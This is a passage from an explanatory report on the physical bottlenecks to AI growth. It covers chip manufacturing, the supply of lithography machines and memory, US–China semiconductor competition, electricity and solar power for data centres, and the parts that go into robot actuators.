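Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A new chip design can increase the supply of computing power without a new factory. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of these shipments doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

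Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on it, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Each costs about $300 million and takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation in a chip factory.

ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines sold in 2025, up from 44 the year before. All but four were the standard "low-NA" type. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that type at about 65 machines in 2026. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110 machines a year. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed supply in both years despite these plans. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply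 in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML is now looking for ways to expand further in 2028, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2030.

The machines go to fabs, where each wafer passes through thousands of steps. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced wafers, Epoch AI estimates. A leading fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Construction times differ between countries. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University, John VerWey found that fabs built in the 2010s took about two and a half years to go from the start of construction to production in the United States, and a little under two years in Taiwan and China. Those averages include fabs for older kinds of chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024, whereas the company's first 5-nanometre fab in Taiwan took a little over two.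 (The names of chipmaking processes, such as 5-nanometre, get smaller as the technology advances.)

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. HBM is made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Epoch reports that all three have effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Memory makers therefore compete with TSMC for these scarce machines.

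Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. The four largest American designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Memory makers can produce more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making less ordinary memory, but each gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports that demand from AI data centres is already tightening the supply of memory for other devices.

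Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS. The company could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, roughly nine times the 2023 level, with the shortfall narrowing from 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026.

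Finished chips need a data centre with a power supply. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy modelled the finances of such projects for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), they estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

### Why AI compute grows faster than chip output

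The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which the sales figures don't yet include.

Earlier steps in the supply chain are growing much more slowly.

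| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 150% |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, end of 2025 to end of 2026 | about 85% |
| Standard EUV machines, 2025 sales to 2026 capacity | about 50% |
| Standard EUV machines, planned for 2027 | 30% |
| Leading-edge wafer capacity, industry projection | 14% |
| All wafer capacity, industry projection | 7% |

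AI compute can grow faster than wafer capacity because each new generation of chips gets more computing from the same area of silicon, and because AI companies can outbid makers of phones and PCs for wafers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers.

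By a rough calculation, AI compute could keep growing 2.5-fold a year for about four and a half years from 2025, at which point AI would be using all advanced wafers. This assumes that the supply of those wafers grows 14 percent a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold a year, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed in 2025. AI's share of the wafers would then have to rise about 1.6-fold a year, from 12 percent in 2025 to half after about three years. Once AI was using all of them, compute growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year unless fabs expanded faster. Memory or electricity could slow growth sooner.

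The 14 percent projection dates from 2025, before this year's rise in ASML's orders, so it may be too low. But even if the figure were much higher, AI compute would still be growing far faster than the factories that supply it.

### The case that AGI would barely speed up chipmaking

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States argues that AGI would do little to close this gap in its first two to three years. The engineer assumes that AGI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that total chip output would then grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year instead of 7 percent, and output of advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2 percent instead of 14 percent. After three years, total output would be only 4 to 6 percent larger than without AGI.

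The engineer argues that production of lithography machines is hard to speed up because ASML relies on specialised suppliers that have limits of their own. AI could take over all the design and planning, but people would still have to grind the mirrors and assemble and calibrate the machines.

Engineers in fabs also have to learn through slow physical tests. A new process at first produces many faulty chips, and engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by running wafers, finding the faults and adjusting the settings. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. One run can take months, and bringing a leading process up to standard has usually taken one to two years. AI could analyse each run almost immediately, but engineers would still have to wait for the next one. Simulation can't yet replace these runs, because nobody fully understands how the steps interact and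 some faults appear only in mass production.

Some processes also take a fixed amount of time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults show up.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots wouldn't change the estimate much. Machines already handle the wafers in a leading fab, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a lot of production, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Technicians are scarce, but colleges can train them in a few weeks to two years.

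The engineer calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess", and the lithography figures behind it need correcting. One passage puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a quarter and another at about 65 a year. The yearly figure matches ASML's capacity for 2026, though the company sold only 48 in 2025. The quarterly figure is at least four times too high, probably because it counts new lithography machines of every kind. ASML sold 67 of these in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third, according to company results reproduced in James Sharp's *ASML* (2025).

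EUV machines are therefore scarcer than the quarterly figure suggests, which supports the engineer's case. But ASML's expansion weakens the claim that the supply of these machines is hard to increase. The company expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, the bottom of the range it had forecast for 2030. It is also selling upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. The engineer would reconsider if AGI helped ASML go from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. ASML's plans, which don't assume AGI, would take it to about 110 a year.

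The other two reasons are mostly about delay. Slow concrete postpones a fab's first chips, but it doesn't stop builders from starting ten fabs at once. The long tuning period applies mainly to new processes, since a company repeating an existing one can use what it has already learned. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The U.S. and China are engaged in a race over chip development* expects TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs to have an easier learning curve than the first.

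A small effect is also likely because the figures cover only two to three years. If a fab takes two to four years to build, few of the fabs that AGI helped to start would be producing chips by then, so most of the early gain would have to come from existing fabs. The engineer's figures are plausible for that period, but they are poor evidence about later years, when the new fabs would open.

### Whether money can buy a larger chip industry

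Binder doubts that chips would limit an industrial explosion for long. In an online discussion of his series, he argued that chipmaking would need only a small share of the economy's physical capital, even if computing were expensive. A society that could double its whole capital stock in a year would have enough capital to make its chip industry many times larger. Binder thinks it could make up for long lead times by building extra capacity in advance. He also said he hadn't investigated the sector in detail and might have missed a bottleneck.

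Another participant replied that a sector's small size doesn't show that it can expand quickly. Even a large increase in spending might not be enough to scale up a very complex industry with long lead times. They also suggested that chips might not hold back the first doubling of the economy but could hold back the fourth.

Recent experience gives some support to each side. TSMC's packaging capacity grew quickly once customers were willing to pay for it. EUV machines are harder to make, and even with record demand, ASML has planned growth of only 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would nearly triple in four years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold. But ASML is planning for today's customers, and it might expand much faster if AGI ran its suppliers and investors expected demand to double every year.

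Chip production might not have to keep pace with the economy at first. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. On Binder's assumption that an eight-chip server could replace about 130 workers, those chips could do the work of very roughly 100 million to 300 million people. If each worker's job took 100 times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates for the human brain, they could replace only 1 million to 3 million, and chips would be scarce from the start.

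The answer therefore depends heavily on software. If algorithms become efficient enough for each chip to do the work of many people, the existing stock of chips would be enough for the several years it takes to build new fabs. If they don't, the economy would need far more leading chips, and ASML's lead times would affect everything else. Simpler machines could use older chips, which fabs can make without EUV.

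### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the United States nor China makes many of the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that over 90 percent of them came from Taiwan. American companies lead in chip design and supply much of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, but they rely on Taiwan's TSMC for manufacturing. TSMC's first Arizona factory should eventually produce up to 30,000 wafers a month, using 4- and 5-nanometre processes. That would be up to 360,000 a year, about a tenth of the 3.2 million to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch estimates were available for chips shipped in 2025. TSMC plans to build more factories in Arizona.

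China has a large chip industry, but it mostly makes older kinds of chip. In 2024, China bought 40 percent of the world's wafer-making equipment. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced machines, and ASML says it has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Chipmakers can get fairly fine patterns from older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing a layer several times, but this costs more and lowers the yield. As of 2025, China could not make 5-nanometre chips efficiently in large numbers.

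The controls still allow sales of some older equipment. In late 2025, ASML could still sell China machines such as the Twinscan NXT:1980Di, according to Heise online's *Lithography systems*. Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. For 2026, ASML expected China to account for about 20 percent of its total sales, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Some of this fall may come from earlier stockpiling rather than the controls.

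Memory may now be a tighter limit on Chinese AI chips than lithography. American controls largely cut China off from foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after December 2024. That month, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028, even though Huawei plans large improvements in its chips. This forecast would be too low if Chinese companies learned to make enough HBM themselves or found ways around the controls.

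The gap in installed compute is smaller, because China has also obtained foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. An earlier count of large computing clusters put China's share at 15 percent in May 2025, according to Epoch AI, but it covered only part of the world's compute and used a different method. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

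Smuggling makes China's total hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch says American rules generally permit. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch's data on computing clusters and treats the Chinese figures in it as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. But even if China had twice as much compute as Epoch's customs-based estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much as China.

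China and the United States would both suffer if a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan. Across the whole economy, Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. In AI, however, the United States has more future growth at stake, because TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip. Existing American data centres could keep running, but the country would get few new chips until fabs elsewhere replaced the lost production.

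## Electricity and solar capacity

Data centres need electricity to run their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware gets about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. But the computing power of the AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the power needed to run each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. The chips are also too expensive to leave idle at night, so developers want electricity around the clock.

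Getting that supply can take years. A large data centre on the grid needs its own transformers, and the local utility may have to add power lines and power stations to serve it. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the wait at three to four years both for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. It used to be about 18 months. The law firm behind Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives shorter ranges, two to four years for large turbines and one to three for large transformers. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, new sites wait up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

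### Power, energy and capacity

Comparisons between countries often mix up several quantities, partly because people measure most of them in gigawatts.

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. A plant's generating capacity is the most power it can produce, and its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum. One gigawatt of solar panels with a capacity factor of 25 percent produces a quarter of a gigawatt on average.

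Grid planners care most about firm capacity, the amount they can count on when supply is tightest. Once a region has many solar panels, adding more provides little firm capacity, because they all stop producing at sunset. Batteries help at first, but a grid that already has plenty of four-hour batteries gains little from more, because its remaining risk comes from shortages longer than four hours.

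A solar factory's capacity is also given in gigawatts, but it refers to the panels the factory can make per year. A factory that makes one gigawatt of panels a year for ten years adds ten gigawatts of generating capacity, which produces an average of 2.5 gigawatts at the same capacity factor.

### Demand and new supply in the two countries

S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to American data centres at about 64 gigawatts in 2025, up 25 percent in a year. The electricity research institute EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts their share of the country's electricity use at 4 to 5 percent. EconoTimes (2026) reports a government forecast that American power stations will produce about 4,390 terawatt-hours in 2026, so EPRI's share equals an average of only 20 to 25 gigawatts. The two figures can't both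 be average consumption, and S&P's is more likely to be the most that the sites can draw. S&P's figure also includes cryptocurrency mining.

Forecasts differ even more. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 74 gigawatts on average. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030 alone. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF now forecasts 194 gigawatts of demand by 2035, about two and a half times its forecast 15 months earlier. Forecasts that change this quickly are a weak basis for deciding how many power stations to build.

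American developers planned a record 86 gigawatts of new generating capacity for 2026, according to official figures cited in Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026). Much of this is solar panels and batteries. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the country is adding barely 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year, and less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. Data centres alone would need more firm capacity than this, and new factories and homes need some too.

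China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage, according to the software company NineTwoThree. If the Chinese turbines and panels run at 15 to 20 percent of capacity on average, they will produce about 65 to 87 gigawatts, which is still more than the American additions could produce at full output.

Some of this power never reaches users, and little of it is for AI. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that 6.6 percent of China's potential solar output was wasted in the first half of 2025 because of oversupply or weak grid connections. It also cites a forecast that China will use 13,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, with data centres taking 3 percent, or about 400 terawatt-hours. That is less than two-thirds of what Smith and colleagues expect American data centres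 to use. Most of the new Chinese supply will go to factories and electric vehicles, although China could redirect some of it to AI if it had more chips.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *China is killing the US on energy* that China's yearly solar manufacturing output is 20 times that of the United States. Comparing finished panels can understate American dependence, because a factory may assemble panels from imported cells. China also dominates the earlier manufacturing steps, including cell production.

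### Running a one-gigawatt data centre on solar power

In that August 2025 interview, Patel spoke to Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded Terraform Industries, which is developing synthetic fuels made with solar power. Handmer worked out what a one-megawatt data centre in Texas would need without a grid connection. The table shows his result multiplied by a thousand.

| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
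|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day | 1 gigawatt × 24 hours | 24 gigawatt-hours |
| Panels to match average use | 1 gigawatt ÷ 25% capacity factor | 4 gigawatts |
| Panels to get through winter | 4 gigawatts × 2.5 | 10 gigawatts |
| Batteries | 24 hours of full use | 24 gigawatt-hours, or 6,000 Tesla Megapacks |
| Land | 1 acre per megawatt of panels | 10,000 acres (40 square kilometres) |

The design aims to supply power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. With 2.5 times as many panels as the average day requires, the site can run on a day with 40 percent of normal sunshine. On darker days it draws on its batteries. Handmer proposes slowing the chips slightly during a run of dark days, which saves a lot of power with a small loss of computing.

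The land estimate is a minimum because it holds only if panels cover the whole site. Handmer assumes panels that convert 25 percent of sunlight into electricity, and an acre completely covered with them produces about one megawatt in full sun. If the panels covered half the ground, leaving room between the rows, the site would need 20,000 acres.

At the usual installed price of about $1 per watt, the panels would cost $10 billion. If storage costs $100 per kilowatt-hour, batteries would add $2.4 billion. Based on Patel's rough figure for a five-gigawatt site, the chips for this one would cost about $50 billion, so the power system would cost about a quarter as much as the chips. Handmer thinks installed solar should cost much less than $1 per watt, since the panels themselves cost only about 8 cents per watt before tariffs.

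### Handmer's case for off-grid solar

Handmer argues that AI companies are "not power cost sensitive" and care mainly about how soon they can get power. He accepts that gas was the sensible choice for the first large sites, because developers could rent turbines and connect them to existing pipelines. But he thinks gas can't expand fast enough. He says manufacturers have already sold the turbines they will make until about 2030, and a manufacturer that expanded its factory would wait three to five years for the extra production. It would then need about 20 years of sales to recover its investment, while competing with solar panels that keep getting cheaper. By his figures, the cost of panels falls by 43 percent each time the total number ever made doubles.

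Solar power with batteries also avoids the need for a grid connection. Power lines carry electricity from places with a surplus to places with a shortage, but a site with its own panels can store its midday surplus in batteries for use at night. In Handmer's plan, a data centre in an empty part of Texas has its own panels and batteries, and the only outside connection it needs is a fibre-optic cable.

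Handmer thinks the United States can make the panels too. He puts American solar manufacturing about five years behind China's and believes a crash programme could build the whole supply chain, from raw silicon to finished panels, in two years or less. Most of the work is automated, so cheap labour gives China little advantage, and American manufacturers have cheaper natural gas. In the meantime, he says, developers could keep importing panels even with a 200 percent tariff. They could afford to, because with panels at 8 cents per watt, the tariff would add $1.6 billion to the one-gigawatt site, about 3 percent of the cost of its chips.

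Handmer's timetable for factories is much less certain. Patel objects that many of Handmer's predictions describe what a country could do with the urgency of the Second World War, rather than what is likely. Powering all 21 gigawatts of the data centres added in 2026 with solar would also take 210 gigawatts of panels and about 500 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Handmer says the United States is on track to make 100 gigawatts of panels a year, but that would be enough for only 10 gigawatts of data centres.

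Patel cites the blogger Austin Vernon's estimate that using fuel-burning generators for a tenth of the electricity in winter would cut the number of panels needed by 60 percent. The same 100 gigawatts of panels could then supply 25 gigawatts of data centres, more than developers are adding this year. Supplying the 84 gigawatts forecast for 2030 would still require about 340 gigawatts of panels a year.

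### Why developers still choose gas

Handmer predicted that most data centres starting construction in 2027 would run mainly on solar power, but developers' plans in 2026 suggest otherwise. About a third of planned American data centres would generate their own power on site, mostly from gas, according to research cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new data centres from 2028.

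The turbine shortage central to Handmer's argument was real, but developers responded by buying other machines that run on gas, such as large piston engines and fuel cells. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting round the turbine makers' limits "proved far easier than many had feared". Handmer underestimated how many ways there are to generate electricity from gas, though he may still be right about the 2030s, when demand could be several times larger.

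Gas also needs no storage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that battery systems currently run down after a few hours. Handmer's design overcomes this by using six times the storage of a four-hour system. That is technically possible, but it makes a solar site more expensive and means waiting for far more equipment.

Developers have become less strict about reliability, which could narrow the gap. Meta aims to have power 99 percent of the time at many of the data centres it builds for itself, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues see this as an advantage for on-site gas, because developers can leave out expensive backup equipment. Looser reliability targets could help solar even more, because some of the panels and batteries in Handmer's design are needed only on the few darkest days of the year.

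### Whether electricity is the main limit on American AI

In *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, which OpenAI helped to fund, CSIS calls access to electricity by far the most pressing need. It says the American power system has essentially no spare capacity, so each extra gigawatt of data centres needs another gigawatt of effective generating capacity. Its article on the electricity bottleneck treats chips as a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already have.

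Epoch AI is more optimistic, describing power as "less of a bottleneck than you think" in the subtitle of its December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware. A company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even from an expensive source. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days.

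At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt site would cost roughly $0.9 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion for its chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring an AI developer tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year. Paying three times the normal price for electricity would therefore cost the developer much less than opening a year late.

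CSIS agrees that developers care far more about speed than price, and it also cites xAI's rented generators. The disagreement is over how much sooner developers can get power by spending more. In 2026, a single well-funded developer seems able to get it much sooner. On-site generation requested now typically starts in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip towards 2030. The shortage of AI chips is further evidence against CSIS's ranking. Memory makers have effectively sold out, which would be surprising if their customers lacked the power to run more chips, although some companies may be buying ahead of need.

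Spending more helps the industry as a whole less. If factories can make only so many turbines and transformers in a year, a developer that pays to get one sooner makes someone else wait. The effects are already visible in PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its latest auction for capacity in 2028 and 2029 fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what PJM needs for reliable service. Wholesale electricity prices in the region were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's estimate that data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase. Other analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts.

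The grid has spare capacity for most of the year, because many power stations run at full output only when demand peaks. In the high-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), existing gas and coal plants supply the extra electricity in 2030 by running more often, since few new plants open in time. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent, all at peak times. A cut of that size is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. But as Ostrovsky admits, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and some local lines would still be too small. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that delivering power to the right place is a more fundamental problem than choosing how to generate it.

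Over the next few years, electricity supply is more likely to delay and relocate American data centres than to stop the leading developers from expanding. If yearly additions approach 84 gigawatts, the makers of engines, turbines, panels and batteries will have to grow several times over, and paying more for the existing supply won't be enough.

### How long energy takes to pay back its own capital

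An economy full of automated factories would need much more electricity than AI does, and its power stations would have to multiply as fast as everything else. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder measures how hard this would be by calculating each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. A short payback time allows fast growth. If solar panels take a year to generate the energy needed to make them, an economy that runs on solar power can't double its panels in much less than a year, even if it uses all its electricity to make more.

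As in his earlier estimates, Binder assumed that robots and AI do all the work and factories run around the clock. He also left out buildings and equipment that only human workers need. The table compares an economy that uses today's mix of energy sources with one that runs entirely on electricity from solar farms.

| Industry | Payback time, today's energy | Payback time, all solar |
|---|---|---|
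| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Whole economy: maximum growth rate (doubling time)** | **1.15 a year (7 months)** | **0.48 a year (17 months)** |

Energy industries take the longest to pay back their capital in both cases, but switching to solar makes the gap between them and other industries much larger. A gas-fired power station gets its energy from fuel that is already in the ground, while a solar farm needs a large area of panels, supports and wiring to collect the same amount. Full electrification therefore cuts the maximum growth rate by more than half.

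Even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

Binder also asks how fast solar power could expand with better technology. Today's panels are heavy because manufacturers build them to last about 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months would do better with thin, light panels that lasted one year. He designed such a system on paper, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, and calculated that within about 10 days it could generate as much energy as was used to make it. Once he included the factories and some delays, the system could double in about 16 days.

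The design depends on cheap robot labour and a kind of perovskite solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also allows for decades of engineering advances. AGI might shorten that time but couldn't eliminate it, since someone would still have to test the panels outdoors and build the factories. The first doublings would rely on solar panels much like today's, so the rate of 0.48 describes them better. Later growth could be far faster if the new panels worked, but Binder thinks robots and chips might then limit it, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than solar panels.

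## Robots and the supply of actuators

In a fully automated economy, robots would have to build and maintain the solar farms, fabs and factories. Developers can copy the software that controls these robots onto any number of machines, but every new body needs its own motors, gears and bearings. Most of these parts go into the actuators that move the robot's joints. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, has 29 joints, so a million robots like it would need about 29 million actuators, not counting those in their hands.

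### Inside an actuator

Most robot actuators start with an electric motor. Current in its coils creates a magnetic field, which pushes against permanent magnets and makes the motor turn. A motor small enough to fit in a joint spins fast but weakly, so it needs a reducer. For example, a 100-to-1 reducer converts 3,000 turns a minute with a turning force of 1 newton-metre into 30 turns a minute with 100 newton-metres, ignoring friction. In joints that need a straight push, a screw converts the rotation into linear motion. Bearings keep the moving parts aligned. Sensors measure the joint's position and sometimes its force, and a driver board uses the measurements to adjust the current many times a second.

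The capacity shares in the table are McKinsey's, and the figure for screws comes from MERICS.

| Part | Why it is hard to make | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Refining rare earths is difficult and polluting, and heat-resistant magnets need especially scarce ones | China has 90% of world capacity |
| Reducers | The gears must mesh with almost no play for millions of cycles | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco of Japan have long led, with growing Chinese competition |
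| Precision ball screws | The threads need extremely accurate grinding | Schaeffler, THK and NSK supply 90% |
| Precision bearings | Tiny errors in shape cause wear and vibration | China has 40% of world capacity |
| Driver boards and power electronics | They must handle large currents in a small, hot space | China has 30% of world capacity |

By common industry estimates, actuators make up about half the cost of a humanoid robot's parts. Chinese manufacturers have made actuators cheap. Unitree's G1 has a list price of $13,500, so even if its 29 joints accounted for the whole price, each would cost less than $470.

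### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

A robot arm modelled on the UR5e, a common machine that works alongside people, would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the US as in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. SemiAnalysis sells industry research and presents the article as a call for action, so it has reasons to stress the gap. But the figure may understate the cost of doing without China, since SemiAnalysis also says that parts labelled "Made in USA" rely heavily on Chinese components and materials.

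The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without any. The estimate is for a robot that Tesla hadn't yet put into mass production, and a larger industry outside China would lower the second figure.

How much the difference matters depends on how well the robots work. Binder's calculation compares an Optimus with labour costing $30 an hour. If the robot could replace that labour day and night, it would earn back the cost of its parts in 9 weeks with Chinese suppliers and 26 weeks without them, so companies would buy it either way. If it worked a 40-hour week at half a person's speed, this would take about a year and a half with Chinese suppliers and more than four years without them. A price gap of this size could therefore decide who sells robots while they are mediocre, but it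 could matter much less as they improve.

### China's controls on magnets

Most robot motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. A little dysprosium or terbium helps the magnets keep their strength when a hard-working joint heats up. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said that month that the rules were affecting Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't have a military use. In October, China announced much broader controls, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended the October controls for a year in November but kept the April licence requirements.

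If a humanoid needs two to four kilograms of rare-earth magnets, a million humanoids would need 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes, or only about one or two percent of world production. American robot makers still risk losing access, because a licensing system lets China delay sales to particular customers or for particular uses while it keeps selling to others. They can rely on stockpiles for a while or design motors without rare earths, but such motors are heavier for the same force. The extra weight matters much more in an arm than in a conveyor, because each joint in an arm has to lift all the joints beyond it.

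### The robots at work now

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Japan installed 44,500, the United States 34,200, South Korea 30,600 and Germany about 27,000. China has a larger manufacturing sector than the United States, but not nearly large enough to explain a ninefold difference. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese robot makers have nearly half of their home market, up from 30 percent in 2020.

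Almost all of these machines are arms that repeat programmed motions, often inside a fenced cell. Humanoids are a tiny industry by comparison. Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, a large share of the 12,800 that MERICS counted for all of China. Unitree's G1 is priced at $13,500, and the American company 1X lists its NEO at $20,000. Humanoids usually cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and these two are much cheaper partly because they are light.

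The companies' plans are far larger. Figure and 1X have opened American factories that could each make about 10,000 robots a year, and Tesla talks of making a million. Tesla promised 10,000 for 2025 but didn't deliver them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of similar forecasts. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst expected a real market for personal robots in ten years. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every household by 2020.

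The best recent evidence from a working factory is a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, moved the arms and hands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

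DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that the company hasn't disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. A success rate of 96 percent means 400 failures in 10,000 attempts. SemiAnalysis says that replacing a worker often requires about 99.99 percent, or one failure in 10,000. A robot that detects and corrects its own mistakes could be useful at a much lower success rate, but the published results don't show how often Apollo did so.

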